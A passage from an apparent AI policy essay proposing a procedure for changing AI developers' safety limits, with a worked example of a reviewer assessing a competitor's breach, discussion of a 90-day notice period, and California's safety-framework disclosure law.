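6. **Changes to this clause.** Anyone who wants to change this clause must follow the same procedure.

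Suppose the limit is a score of 60 on an agreed test. On 1 March a developer reports that a competitor has released a model scoring 65 without the required safeguards, and asks for a limit of 70. The limit can't change before 30 May. If the reviewer confirms the breach and nobody can stop the competitor, the reviewer may approve a limit of 65 and refuse 70, because the evidence supports no more than 65. If the reviewer can't establish the competitor's score, the limit stays at 60.

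Under this clause, Anthropic could not have dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 for the reason it gave, which was that it expected competitors to move ahead without adequate safeguards. It said they had not yet done so. It could have applied later with evidence that they had.

The most serious objection to the 90-day notice is that a developer that obeys the limit while a competitor ignores it could lose most of a lead of a few months. Shortening the notice would reduce that loss but leave the reviewer less time to check a claim that the developer has an incentive to exaggerate. Acting quickly against the competitor would be better, so the reviewer must consider that first. When the competitor is beyond the law's reach, the developer will have to accept some loss so that the limit does not lapse at the first report of a breach.

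A company that adopts the clause voluntarily can also delete it, regardless of what the sixth paragraph says. California already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, so its legislature could add a stronger version of the clause to that law. For now, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The developer decides on the change itself, and the public may learn of it only afterwards.
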